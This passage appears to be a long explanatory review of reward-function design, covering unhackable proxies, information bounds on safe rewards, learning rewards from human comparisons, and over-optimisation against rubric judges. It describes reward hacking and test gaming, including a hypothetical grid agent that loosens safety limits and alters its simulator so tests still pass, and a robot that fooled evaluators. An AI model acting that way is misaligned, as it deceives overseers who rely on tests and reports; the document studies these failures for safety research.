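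The same paper estimated how common such failures are by generating random tasks in small worlds, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. But a random set of policies is not much like a task anyone would set, so these figures don't show how often designers will run into the problem.

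Vamplew and colleagues, who argued that scalar reward is not enough for general intelligence, object to combining different aims into one number. The usual method is to give each aim a weight and add up the results. Suppose a delivery robot has three possible policies, and the designer scores each for speed and for care with the cargo:

- a reckless policy scores 10 for speed and 0 for care
- a timid policy scores 0 for speed and 10 for care
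- a moderate policy scores 4 for both

The designer prefers the moderate policy because it does tolerably well at both speed and care, but no weighting of the two scores makes it the highest-earning policy. If speed has a weight of w and care a weight of 1 − w, the reckless policy earns 10w, the timid one earns 10(1 − w), and the moderate one always earns 4. Whatever w is, at least one of the two extremes earns 5 or more. Choosing between the extremes by coin toss would average 5 on both scores, but each delivery would still be either reckless or extremely slow.

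### Adding memory or more rewards

One reply is that the state in these examples held too little information. In the two-room task, we can add one bit to the state to record which door the agent used last, and give a reward of 1 whenever it uses the other door. The agent then does best by alternating, so it uses door 1 in one room and door 2 in the other, as the task requires. For "always move in the same direction", the state would have to include the direction of the previous move.

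Memory also helps the delivery robot. If the state includes running totals for speed and care, the robot can earn the smaller of the two at the end of each delivery. The moderate policy then earns 4 and the extreme policies earn 0. But this reward arrives only once per delivery, so it has the same difficulties as other sparse rewards.

A larger memory also makes learning harder. To remember which of 1,000 rooms it has visited, an agent needs 1,000 extra bits, which multiplies the number of possible states by 2^1000. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives a similar reason for focusing on rewards that don't depend on the past. Reward machines track progress through a task in a small number of stages, so they store only the part of the past that affects the reward.

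Vamplew and colleagues prefer to keep the aims separate and give the agent several rewards. The agent can then learn a range of policies with different trade-offs, and people can choose among them after seeing what each one does. If their priorities change, they can pick another policy without training a new agent. Someone still has to decide which aims should have their own reward, and the agent can hack each of those rewards like any other.

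Neither remedy covers every task. Suppose a security robot should choose between two routes by tossing a coin, so that burglars can't predict where it will be. If tossing the coin earns the highest possible average reward, both routes must earn the same, and a robot that always takes the left one does equally well. A reward with memory could penalise repetition, but a robot that alternated between the routes would then score at least as well as one that tossed a coin, and burglars could easily learn the pattern. The designer can solve this by adding a simulated burglar to the training environment that learns to predict the robot. A simple reward for catching the burglar then gives the robot a reason to be unpredictable.

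## How much must a reward function say about what people want?

A chess program needs the rules of chess to play, and those rules define a win. Its reward function only has to refer to that definition, which takes very little code. A household robot also needs to know how its environment works, for example that paper burns. But this knowledge doesn't determine whether it should burn a pile of old letters, because one owner might want to get rid of them and another might want to keep them.

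An owner's preferences are also facts about the world, so a complete description of the environment would include them. The reward function would still have to specify which facts are the preferences and what counts as acting on them. By the earlier counting argument, reward functions of at most b bits can select fewer than 2^(b+1) policies in a given environment. The more ways people's wishes could differ, the more bits a designer needs to single out the right policy. The number of extra bits depends on how much error in the reward the designer can tolerate.

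### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, tolerate no error at all. They call a proxy unhackable if a change of policy that raises the expected proxy total never lowers the expected true total. In their example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms and earns a fixed reward for each:

| True reward for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy reward | Misleading comparison |
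|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | none |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | attic alone scores above bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | none |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | attic and bedroom score above kitchen alone |

So a simplified reward can be safe here. Roughly, the details it leaves out must together matter no more than any single thing it includes.

Even the safe proxies fail once the robot may act at random. For example, under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, a robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing averages 0.5, while a robot that always cleans the kitchen earns 0. Under the true reward, the first robot still averages 0.5 but the second earns 1, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

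The same problem arises in every environment. Suppose a proxy is unhackable, and neither it nor the true reward gives all policies the same total. Then some policy is best under both rewards, and some policy is worst under both. The robot can toss a weighted coin at the start, and follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. For any other policy, some value of λ gives this mixture the same true total as the policy, and some value gives it the same proxy total. If these values differ, say 0.3 for the true reward and 0.7 for the proxy, then the mixture with λ = 0.5 has a higher true total than the policy but a lower proxy total, which an unhackable proxy rules out. An unhackable proxy must therefore rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

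Skalse and colleagues prove the same for policies that make a fresh random choice at every step. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic, meaning that they almost never choose at random. A finite world has finitely many fully deterministic policies, and if we consider only those, an unhackable proxy with a different ranking always exists. But the proof constructs this proxy from the true reward, which the designer doesn't have.

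This standard is much stricter than a designer needs. One misranked pair makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never find either policy. An agent that learns to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, as Skalse and colleagues point out, so it hardly matters that a dish-washing reward would undervalue doing so. Their result does imply that any reward for a narrow task can conflict with people's broader values, but it doesn't show how much harm the conflict would cause.

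### What happens to the things a reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the harm from proxies that omit some of what people care about. In its model, people want more of several quantities, but limited resources prevent all of them from growing at once. One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue (a), engagement quality (b), content diversity (c) and community well-being (d). The true utility is a + b + c + d, and the limit on resources is a² + b² + c² + d² ≤ 100. Well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality.

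As long as c or d is above its minimum, the agent can lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on a or b. It can therefore settle only where both omitted quantities are at their minimum. Suppose that this minimum is 0, that the proxy is a + b, and that the website starts out with little revenue:

| a and b (each) | c and d (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
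| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy helps at first, because the website had neglected revenue and engagement. A designer who checked the results halfway would conclude that the reward worked.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that true utility can fall below any level if some omitted quantity can fall far enough. Their result requires that changing the world too much in any direction be either impossible or very bad. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth objects that this condition excludes every utility function with a worst possible value, and that omitted quantities may not be able to fall very far. In one of his examples, people value x + y, neither quantity can go below 0, and limited resources require 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. An agent that maximises x alone reaches x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, which is worse than x = y = 3 but slightly better than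 x = y = 2.

Neth suggests a different condition. Maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse if some omitted quantity is now above its minimum and every possible world with that quantity at its minimum is worse than the present one. Breathable air is a plausible example. But his result, like theirs, doesn't show how soon the harm begins.

A reward can also go wrong by including too much, as with the fixed bonus in the three-room example. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for an intermediate step can keep an agent at that step forever if reaching the goal means a long wait before it can earn anything more.

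None of these results measures how long a reward function must be. If someone could measure diversity, adding it to the website's proxy would take only a few characters of code, but the hard part is knowing everything that belongs in the formula.

### A lower bound in bits

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) derived a minimum number of bits that a reward function must contain about what people want. In their model, an outcome can be everything the agent observes from start to finish, and the true reward r* gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer supplies some information about r*, and this information determines a proxy reward r̂. The agent knows how its environment works and follows a policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

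The proxy may come from hand-written code, human feedback, written principles or a mixture. The result depends only on the mutual information I(r*; r̂), the number of bits the proxy carries about the true reward. If the designer always sends k bits, this information cannot exceed k.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorant agent. One knows nothing about its environment or the reward. An untrained network controlling a humanoid robot, for example, makes the robot fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. They call the best average true reward from such a policy the contemporary value, V₀. The other agent knows its environment perfectly but maximises a reward unrelated to anything people want. A superintelligent robot might, for example, rearrange the world to match a random pattern. They call the best average true reward from such an agent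 the primordial value, V̄.

They have in mind situations where V̄ is close to 0 and V₀ is much higher. A catastrophe is an average true reward below some threshold V† between the two. The word therefore covers anything clearly worse than leaving the world alone, and the threshold determines how much worse it must be.

Their Theorem 1 applies when the rewards of different outcomes are independent of one another, and also independent of what the agent can achieve. If the agent's average true reward is at least V†, then

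I(r*; r̂) ≥ D(V† ‖ q) / p

Here q is a baseline term, V̄ + σ̄/2, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when an agent pursues the best unrelated goal. The attainability p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about one particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, for whichever outcome is easiest to bring about. D is the divergence between two probabilities:

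D(a ‖ q) = a log₂(a/q) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − q))

For a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, D is 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.505 ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits. If p is one in a million, a safe proxy must carry at least 2.33 million bits about the true reward.

A special case shows where the division by p comes from. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, with a true reward of 1, and the rest have a true reward of 0. The outcomes are split at random into a million groups, and the environment allows only the outcomes in one group. The designer doesn't know which group this is, and the agent will choose the outcome in it with the highest proxy reward. For that choice to be safe half the time, the proxy must carry an average of at least 2.33 bits about each group. The designer has to prepare for all million groups, although the agent will face only one.

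The total of 2.33 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes. If people supply it by comparing pairs of outcomes, each comparison provides at most one bit, so they need at least 2.33 million comparisons. At a minute each, those would take roughly 19 years of full-time work, which a large company could easily pay for. With an attainability of one in a billion, the work would take 19,000 years.

Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger figures for an agent that maintains a company's software. They say that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But those terabytes would describe an outcome exactly, whereas D counts only the bits needed to pick out a safe one. With a threshold of 0.5, D reaches one terabyte only if q is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Multiplying terabytes by billions therefore exaggerates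 the bound, though it can still be enormous if p is small enough.

### A crude reward and a weaker agent

Suppose the software runs an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, people at the utility company keep running the grid as they do now. Random changes would also do little damage, because getting a change accepted takes considerable skill. A highly skilled agent is more dangerous. Its proxy reward might penalise outages and favour code that passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent could reduce outages by loosening these limits, and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. The grid would then be at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

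The company could forbid both tricks once it knew about them. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can rule out any particular failure this way, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

A less capable agent might never find the tricks. Marklund and colleagues model limited capability with an agent that starts from an even choice among the best uninformed policies and moves away from it only as far as the proxy justifies. The agent picks the probabilities P that maximise

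λ × (expected proxy reward) − D(P ‖ P₀)

where P₀ is the even choice, D is now the divergence between the two sets of probabilities, and λ is the optimisation pressure. In the solution, each policy's probability is proportional to e^(λ × its expected proxy reward).

Suppose there are 1,000 such policies. The proxy reward equals the true reward for 999 of them, of which 500 have a reward of 0.6 and 499 have a reward of 0.4. The remaining policy exploits an error in the proxy, so its proxy reward is 1 but its true reward is −1.

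| Pressure λ | Probability of the exploit | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.53 |
| 10 | 8.8% | 0.44 |
| 20 | 85% | −0.77 |

Some pressure helps, because it favours the better ordinary policies before the exploit becomes likely. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. They prove that however few bits the designer can send, some proxy within that limit beats V₀ at some level of pressure, as long as the uninformed policies sometimes differ in how good they really are.

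The theorem doesn't guarantee that a given proxy will help, or that any gain will be large. The proxy in the proof is a faint copy of the true reward with random noise added, while the errors in real proxies are often systematic. Developers limit how strongly a model is optimised for the proxy by penalising it for moving too far from its pretrained behaviour or by stopping training early, but both methods also limit how useful the agent can become.

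### How much the bound depends on its assumptions

Theorem 1 depends largely on outcomes being independent, so that knowing one blackout is bad provides no information about whether a blackout that begins a second later is also bad. Preferences like these require a long reward function, as in the case of the designer who wanted an agent to follow a coin-toss table. But real preferences have patterns, so a phrase as short as "no blackouts" covers a vast number of outcomes.

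Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known categories. Outcomes in the same category have the same reward, and rewards are independent across categories. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a given category. They argue that p could still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

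This argument can change the bound by a factor of a million. Suppose each category contains 10 million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and actions have predictable results. If the outcomes in a category are either all attainable or all unattainable, p stays at one in a million and the bound at 2.33 million bits. If each outcome's chance is independent of the others, the agent can reach at least one of them with a probability of 99.995%, and the bound falls to 2.33 bits. The lower figure seems closer to the truth for a broad category such as "the grid keeps running with its safety limits in place", because a capable agent could probably achieve some version of it in almost any realistic environment.

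But this version assumes that the agent already knows the categories. Someone has to work out which outcomes people regard as equivalent, and that is itself information about what people want. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

Also, people's wishes probably depend on what is attainable. They developed in the world as it is, and a world much like it is possible and, for most people, tolerable.

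The agent in the model also finds the best policy for its proxy in the real environment. Trained agents often fall well short of this, and many stop learning before deployment. Marklund and colleagues note that agents that have stopped learning no longer explicitly maximise a reward, and that it remains to be shown when they are safe. An agent's learned values may also differ from the reward, as in CoinRun, so even a reward with enough bits wouldn't guarantee safety.

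The assumption that designers fix the reward in advance may be the easiest to drop. In the case with a million groups, suppose the agent first finds out which group is possible and then asks a person about that group's outcomes one at a time. Since 1% of them are safe, the agent needs about 100 questions on average to find a safe one, whereas a reward fixed in advance needs millions of bits.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove something similar for their model. A person repeatedly gives the agent a new proxy made up of the quantities that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. If the agent wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too quickly between updates, true utility keeps rising until the most important quantities matter equally. Neth replies that the person would have to be able to measure every quantity, in which case a proxy is hardly necessary. He considers a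 less demanding strategy of stopping the agent whenever things seem to be getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. This works only if people notice the harm in time and the agent lets them switch it off.

### What a pretrained model already knows

The designer may not have to supply most of the information about what people want. Pretraining text is full of people describing what they want, fear and regret, and a language model learns a great deal from it. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* sets out a dispute about how much this helps. Yudkowsky once illustrated how hard it is to specify a wish by describing a genie that gets someone's mother out of a building by throwing her out. Critics reply that common sense turned out to be fairly easy to teach, because language models usually do what people intend. If they are right, a designer could write a short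 instruction and let a pretrained model interpret it.

The shortest description of the true reward might be far shorter given a pretrained model than without one. This is consistent with the bound, which counts all the information the proxy carries about the true reward, whatever its source. By Ord's figures, 10^13 tokens at about 3 bits each provide 3 × 10^13 bits, roughly 13 million times the 2.33 million bits in the example. Only a small fraction of those bits needs to be about human preferences.

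In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how much information a model needs for a new task. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score. The program can use a language model's weights, which don't count towards its length, and can contain training examples, a small adapter or a prompt. In tests on mathematics, translation and following instructions, programs of at most 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) were enough for strong performance on some tasks.

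Models fresh from pretraining often needed programs of megabytes or even gigabytes to reach their best scores, while models with further training needed far shorter ones. Pretraining had made good performance possible, but more information was needed before a short program could produce it. The later training may therefore have supplied some of the bits that a designer saves.

These scores are also averages over ordinary test questions, whereas a capable agent searches for the outcome its reward function rates highest. Suppose a model judges 99.9% of outcomes correctly and the agent can choose among a million. The model misjudges about 1,000 of them, and if one of these is harmful and gets the top score, the agent will choose it. Nobody has shown that a model's judgments of human preferences remain accurate under such a search, especially for outcomes unlike those in its training text. A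 short instruction might also pick out something close to what people want but different from it, such as what they would approve of at first glance.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger reply that the main problem was always to make an AI care about human values, not to make it understand them. If the designer uses the model's judgements as the reward, as the next section describes, the model's knowledge affects what training reinforces, but whether the agent comes to value the same things depends on what it learns from that reward.

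## How far does learning the reward function solve the problem?

People can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't define. Few could write a formula that uses a robot's sensor readings to score how well it scrambled an egg, but most could watch two attempts and pick the better one. Reward learning uses such judgements as evidence. The designer supplies comparisons, examples or written criteria, and a trained model, called a reward model, uses them to compute the reward. The designer no longer has to choose a penalty for every possible spill, but the reward model has to generalise correctly from this evidence to behaviour that nobody has judged.

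### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled up an older idea to deep neural networks. Their method trains a policy and a reward model at the same time, through three processes that run side by side:

1. The policy acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts.
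2. The program selects pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them.
3. Supervised training fits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

To connect rewards with choices, the method uses the Bradley-Terry model. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the reward model assigns to the steps in each clip, then

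P(the person prefers clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. If R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1 is 73%. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability predicted for the person's choice, which is 0.31 if they chose clip 1 and 1.31 if they chose clip 2. Training therefore makes a larger correction if they chose clip 2, lowering the rewards for steps like those in clip 1 and raising them for steps like those in clip 2. A single comparison doesn't show which step was good, but many comparisons raise the reward for whatever the preferred clips have in common.

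Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability then never exceeds 95%, so one careless answer can't distort the rewards too much.

They used the method to teach a backflip to Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, it could flip, land upright and repeat. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Their formula was

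r = b × (1 + 0.3h + 0.1p + 0.05s)

where b is how fast the body rotates backwards, h is its height, p combines the forces and speeds at the joints, and s is its backward speed. This also produced a backflip, but a much less elegant one.

By OpenAI's count, the comparisons supplied about 900 bits. The code for the hand-written reward was not much longer, at about 200 characters, or 1,600 bits. **Because the formula was short, the comparisons mainly saved the work of finding it rather than writing it out.** People could compare two clips by watching them, without having to work out how a good backflip would show up in the sensor readings.

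This was one task, and the researchers gave the feedback themselves. In other experiments, contractors who had read only a sentence or two about each task supplied most of the comparisons. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons gave results close to those from the tasks' own reward functions. Results on Atari games with 5,500 comparisons were mixed. In the racing game *Enduro*, the agent did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In *Q\*bert*, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

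The method still needs people during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, the reward model had no data on behaviour that appeared later. In *Pong*, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to very long rallies. Designers who use comparisons still have to watch the agent and respond to what it does, though they no longer have to rewrite code.

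People can also misjudge what they see. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators approved of this, and the reward model learned from their approval. The researchers solved the problem by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to see.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to language models and included the penalty, described in the previous section, for moving too far from the pretrained model.

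### What behaviour reveals about wants

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from what people do rather than from their judgements, usually on the assumption that they act optimally apart from random errors. But many human errors are systematic. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An algorithm that treated these offers as nearly optimal would get people's values wrong, however much data it had.

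The algorithm therefore has to infer both what a person wants and how they turn wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call the second part the planner, p, so a person with reward function R has the policy p(R). They ask whether we can identify the right planner and reward function by choosing the simplest pair that fits the person's behaviour.

Suppose we watch a beginner at chess who often loses her queen. These explanations predict exactly the same moves:

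| What she wants | How she chooses a move |
|---|---|
| To win | She looks one move ahead and misses some threats |
| Nothing | She makes these moves whatever she wants |
| To make exactly these moves | She takes the move with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid exactly these moves | She takes the move with the lowest immediate reward |
| To lose | She aims for the opposite of what she wants, looks one move ahead and misses some threats |

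Someone who wanted to help her would need to know which explanation is right, but they couldn't find out by watching more of her games. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, they couldn't find out by choosing the simplest explanation either. If a pair fits her policy π, a short program can compute π by applying the planner to the reward function, so the pair's description can't be much shorter than K(π). The three middle explanations consist of π plus a line or two of code, so they are about as short as possible. The first and last explanations differ in length by only a couple of minus signs.

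They also argue that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the three middle ones, because it has to specify which of her moves are mistakes and how serious they are. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* says more simply that people's preferences and biases together contain more information than their behaviour does. As evidence, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and people, and that a person may change their mind.

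One published reply is that the sensible explanation might be the shortest. If the beginner's brain produces moves by wanting to win and looking ahead, the shortest program for her policy may contain that desire and a planner. The three middle explanations would then be slightly longer, because each would be this program plus a little extra code. The sensible explanation may be very complicated, but this doesn't matter if every other way of producing the same moves is at least as complicated.

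According to the reply, a similar argument would also rule out simple explanations in physics. We could "explain" the history of the universe by saying that its initial state already contained all of it and that the laws of nature do nothing. Yet few people would conclude that a preference for simplicity can't help physicists find the real laws.

The reply shows that the argument has a gap, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer. But if it is shorter, it would be shorter by only a few bits, and even that margin might not rule out the last one, since "+1 for a win, −1 for a loss, maximise" is as long as "−1 for a win, +1 for a loss, minimise". A physicist who only wants to predict events can ignore such differences, but an agent that tries to give someone what she wants can't. The shortest program for her behaviour might also not divide neatly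 into a planner and a reward function, and someone would then have to decide which of its parts count as what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the algorithm needs "normative assumptions", which it can't learn from behaviour alone. People must share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about what other people want and what mistakes they make. The Bradley-Terry model makes one such assumption, that people are more likely to choose a clip the more they prefer it. This assumption rules out an evaluator who always picks the worse clip, but it is wrong when evaluators are systematically fooled, as they were by the gripper. *Preferences and biases* suggests that an AI that already understood human concepts might need only a short instruction that refers to those concepts.

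### Criteria in words

Language models let designers describe what they want in ordinary language. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, and a language model selects which of two responses better fits a principle. Its choices replace some of the human comparisons used to train the reward model.

A rubric is more specific, because it lists criteria for a single question. A language model acts as the judge and decides whether a response meets each criterion. In the simplest case, the reward is

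R = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

For a question about a child's fever, the rubric might give a weight of 5 to stating when to see a doctor, 3 to asking the child's age, and 2 to clear language. A clear response that says when to see a doctor but doesn't ask about age would score 0.7. Rubrics make reinforcement learning possible on questions with no single correct answer, and people can read a rubric to see what the training rewards.

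Physicians wrote the rubrics for the 1,000 questions in HealthBench-Hard, a medical benchmark. Training can require many more rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used about 32,000 training questions in medicine and science, each with its own rubric. *MetaRubric* (2026) lists methods that generate rubrics on a large scale, let the model being trained grade itself, or train the rubric writer together with the judge. With such methods, people might neither write the criteria nor grade the answers.

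Language models can also write a reward function as code. In Eureka, a 2023 system from Nvidia and several universities, GPT-4 received a simulator's code and a description of the task. It wrote a batch of reward functions, agents trained on them, and GPT-4 used the results to revise the best one. Its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52% on a normalised scale.

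However, Eureka needed a separate measure of success, written by people for each task, to choose the best candidate. People therefore decided what counted as success, and GPT-4 took over the work of turning that measure into a dense reward, which is where the experts in Booth and colleagues' grid study went wrong.

### Where the rest of the reward comes from

A reward model may have billions of parameters, but 100,000 comparisons provide at most about 100,000 bits of information. Much of the rest of its content comes from pretraining, because developers usually build reward models from language models.

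Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested how a reward model's scores depend on the language model it is built on. They had reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The same developer had trained two of these models on the same comparisons, but the one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

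Across 10 reward models and 54 versions of the question, the models built on Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement, while the models built on Gemma favoured words about relationships. The underlying language models already differed in the same way before reward training.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them narrowed over the first third of training but no further. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. With reward models built on Qwen, a gap remained even after 100,000. These tests mostly used one-word answers, so they don't show how much the differences would matter in longer answers, such as a page of medical advice.

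The previous section raised the possibility that pretraining supplies most of the information about what people want. These results suggest that it supplies a lot, but that developers who choose a base model also choose some of the reward model's values, perhaps without knowing it.

Some of the content may simply be wrong, even if the labels are perfect. Michaud and colleagues trained reward models on the true rewards from simple games and then examined what they had learned. In one game, an agent moves around a small grid and gets a reward of 1 when it covers a goal block. They traced which pixels affected the reward model's output, and also gave it artificial scenes:

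| Scene | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, one of which the agent has just reached | 1 | close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks, one of which the agent has just reached | 1 | negative |

The reward model had learned to output 1 whenever it detected no goal block. This always gave the right answer during training, because the block is hidden when the agent covers it. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, another reward model relied mainly on the score display at the edge of the screen.

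Policies trained on the faulty grid reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one, even in a version of the game with two goals. The mistake would matter in a game where the agent could destroy the goal blocks, because the learned reward would favour doing so. An error in a reward model can therefore go unnoticed until an agent is able to exploit it and has trained long enough to learn how.

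### Training against an imperfect judge

Researchers call the usual result over-optimisation. As training continues, the reward model's score keeps rising, but the true quality of the behaviour rises at first and then falls. Gao and colleagues measured this pattern for learned reward models in 2023. Marklund and colleagues' model of optimisation pressure predicts a similar pattern.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's responses on HealthBench-Hard. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen below that by step 600, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about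 22 points from its peak.

They suggest that general criteria such as "well-organized" are easier to exploit. A model that learns to open every answer with a tidy list can meet that criterion on thousands of questions without improving the content.

This decline occurs only if the judge's errors favour behaviour that training can find. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a judge that is too generous by the same amount to every response still ranks them correctly, so selecting responses by its scores does no harm. In one case the paper describes, a change to a model's prompt raised a score for the quality of its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the vocabulary that the score rewarded, but it was no more precise at identifying defects.

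Rubric scores can mislead because the judge applies the criteria wrongly or because the criteria leave something out. To separate these causes, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak or a strong judge, and had three leading models check the judges' decisions:

| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the three models before training | 83% in medicine, 76% in science | 92% in both |
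| Newly credited criteria that all three models rejected, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed at 15–21% |
| Newly credited criteria that all three models rejected, science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed at 19–28% |
| Score on HealthBench | peaked at 0.293, then fell | still rising at 0.316 |

The weak judge was right about most criteria before training, but by the end of training most of the new credit it gave was undeserved. Its accuracy on ordinary responses therefore did not reliably predict its accuracy on the responses that training favoured. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, such as crediting a response that met only half of a two-part criterion or that discussed the right topic without making the required claim.

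A better judge did not make up for gaps in the rubrics. Judges using the rubrics preferred the responses of the model trained with the strong judge, but judges comparing the responses without rubrics still preferred the original model's. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Its gains were mostly on criteria that check whether a response includes certain content, so it may simply have learned to include more. This resembles the website example in the previous section, where an agent that maximised revenue and engagement gave up everything the reward left out.

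Several methods reduce over-optimisation. Yang and colleagues left out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick would always earn a reward. On science questions, this raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%. The score still declined during training, but by less, and its peak barely changed. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) gives less weight to a rubric score when a second judge, which doesn't use the rubric, disagrees with it. This raised an independent judge's score from 0.2706 to 0.3174, although the rubric score fell slightly. *RubricArmor* (2026) is meant to repair faulty rubrics before training.

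Another option is to stop training when quality peaks. A stronger judge can detect the peak, but the one Yang and colleagues used cost 20 times as much as the judge they trained with. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal. They had the model write responses with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same responses without the rubric. This likelihood rose as the model absorbed the rubric's criteria, and it always peaked within 100 training steps of the three models' score.

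### Judging what experts find difficult

All these methods assume that someone, or some stronger model, can tell which behaviour is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this assumption on proposals for AI safety research, where even experts often disagree. Four researchers at a time scored proposals written by a language model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was confident in their scores and had rated one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale.

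The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models, including some of the best at other tasks, were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor Fable could give a considered opinion, because the people had only about 10 minutes per proposal and Fable used little computation and couldn't search the web.

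If the labels are correct and a judge's errors are random, a judge with accuracy q provides 1 − H(q) bits per comparison, where H is the entropy formula from the section on reward information. A judge with 77% accuracy provides about 0.22 bits and one with 60% accuracy provides about 0.03, so the less accurate judge would need to make nearly eight times as many comparisons to provide the same information. More comparisons would not correct systematic errors, such as a preference for proposals that sound confident, and the model being trained would probably learn to exploit them.

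The human labels are also unreliable. The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussion, and the 77% applies to pairs selected for confident judgements. Better reward models alone would not be enough for research of this kind, because they would still learn from these labels. One proposal, recursive reward modelling, is to train AI assistants to help people with parts of the evaluation.

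Byrnes, whose theory of the brain's innate rewards appeared earlier, thinks researchers have neglected what to reward. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He calls for a field of "reward function design", which would cover existing ideas such as reward shaping, curiosity and inverse reinforcement learning. It would also study how the brain's reward function leads people to feel compassion and follow norms.

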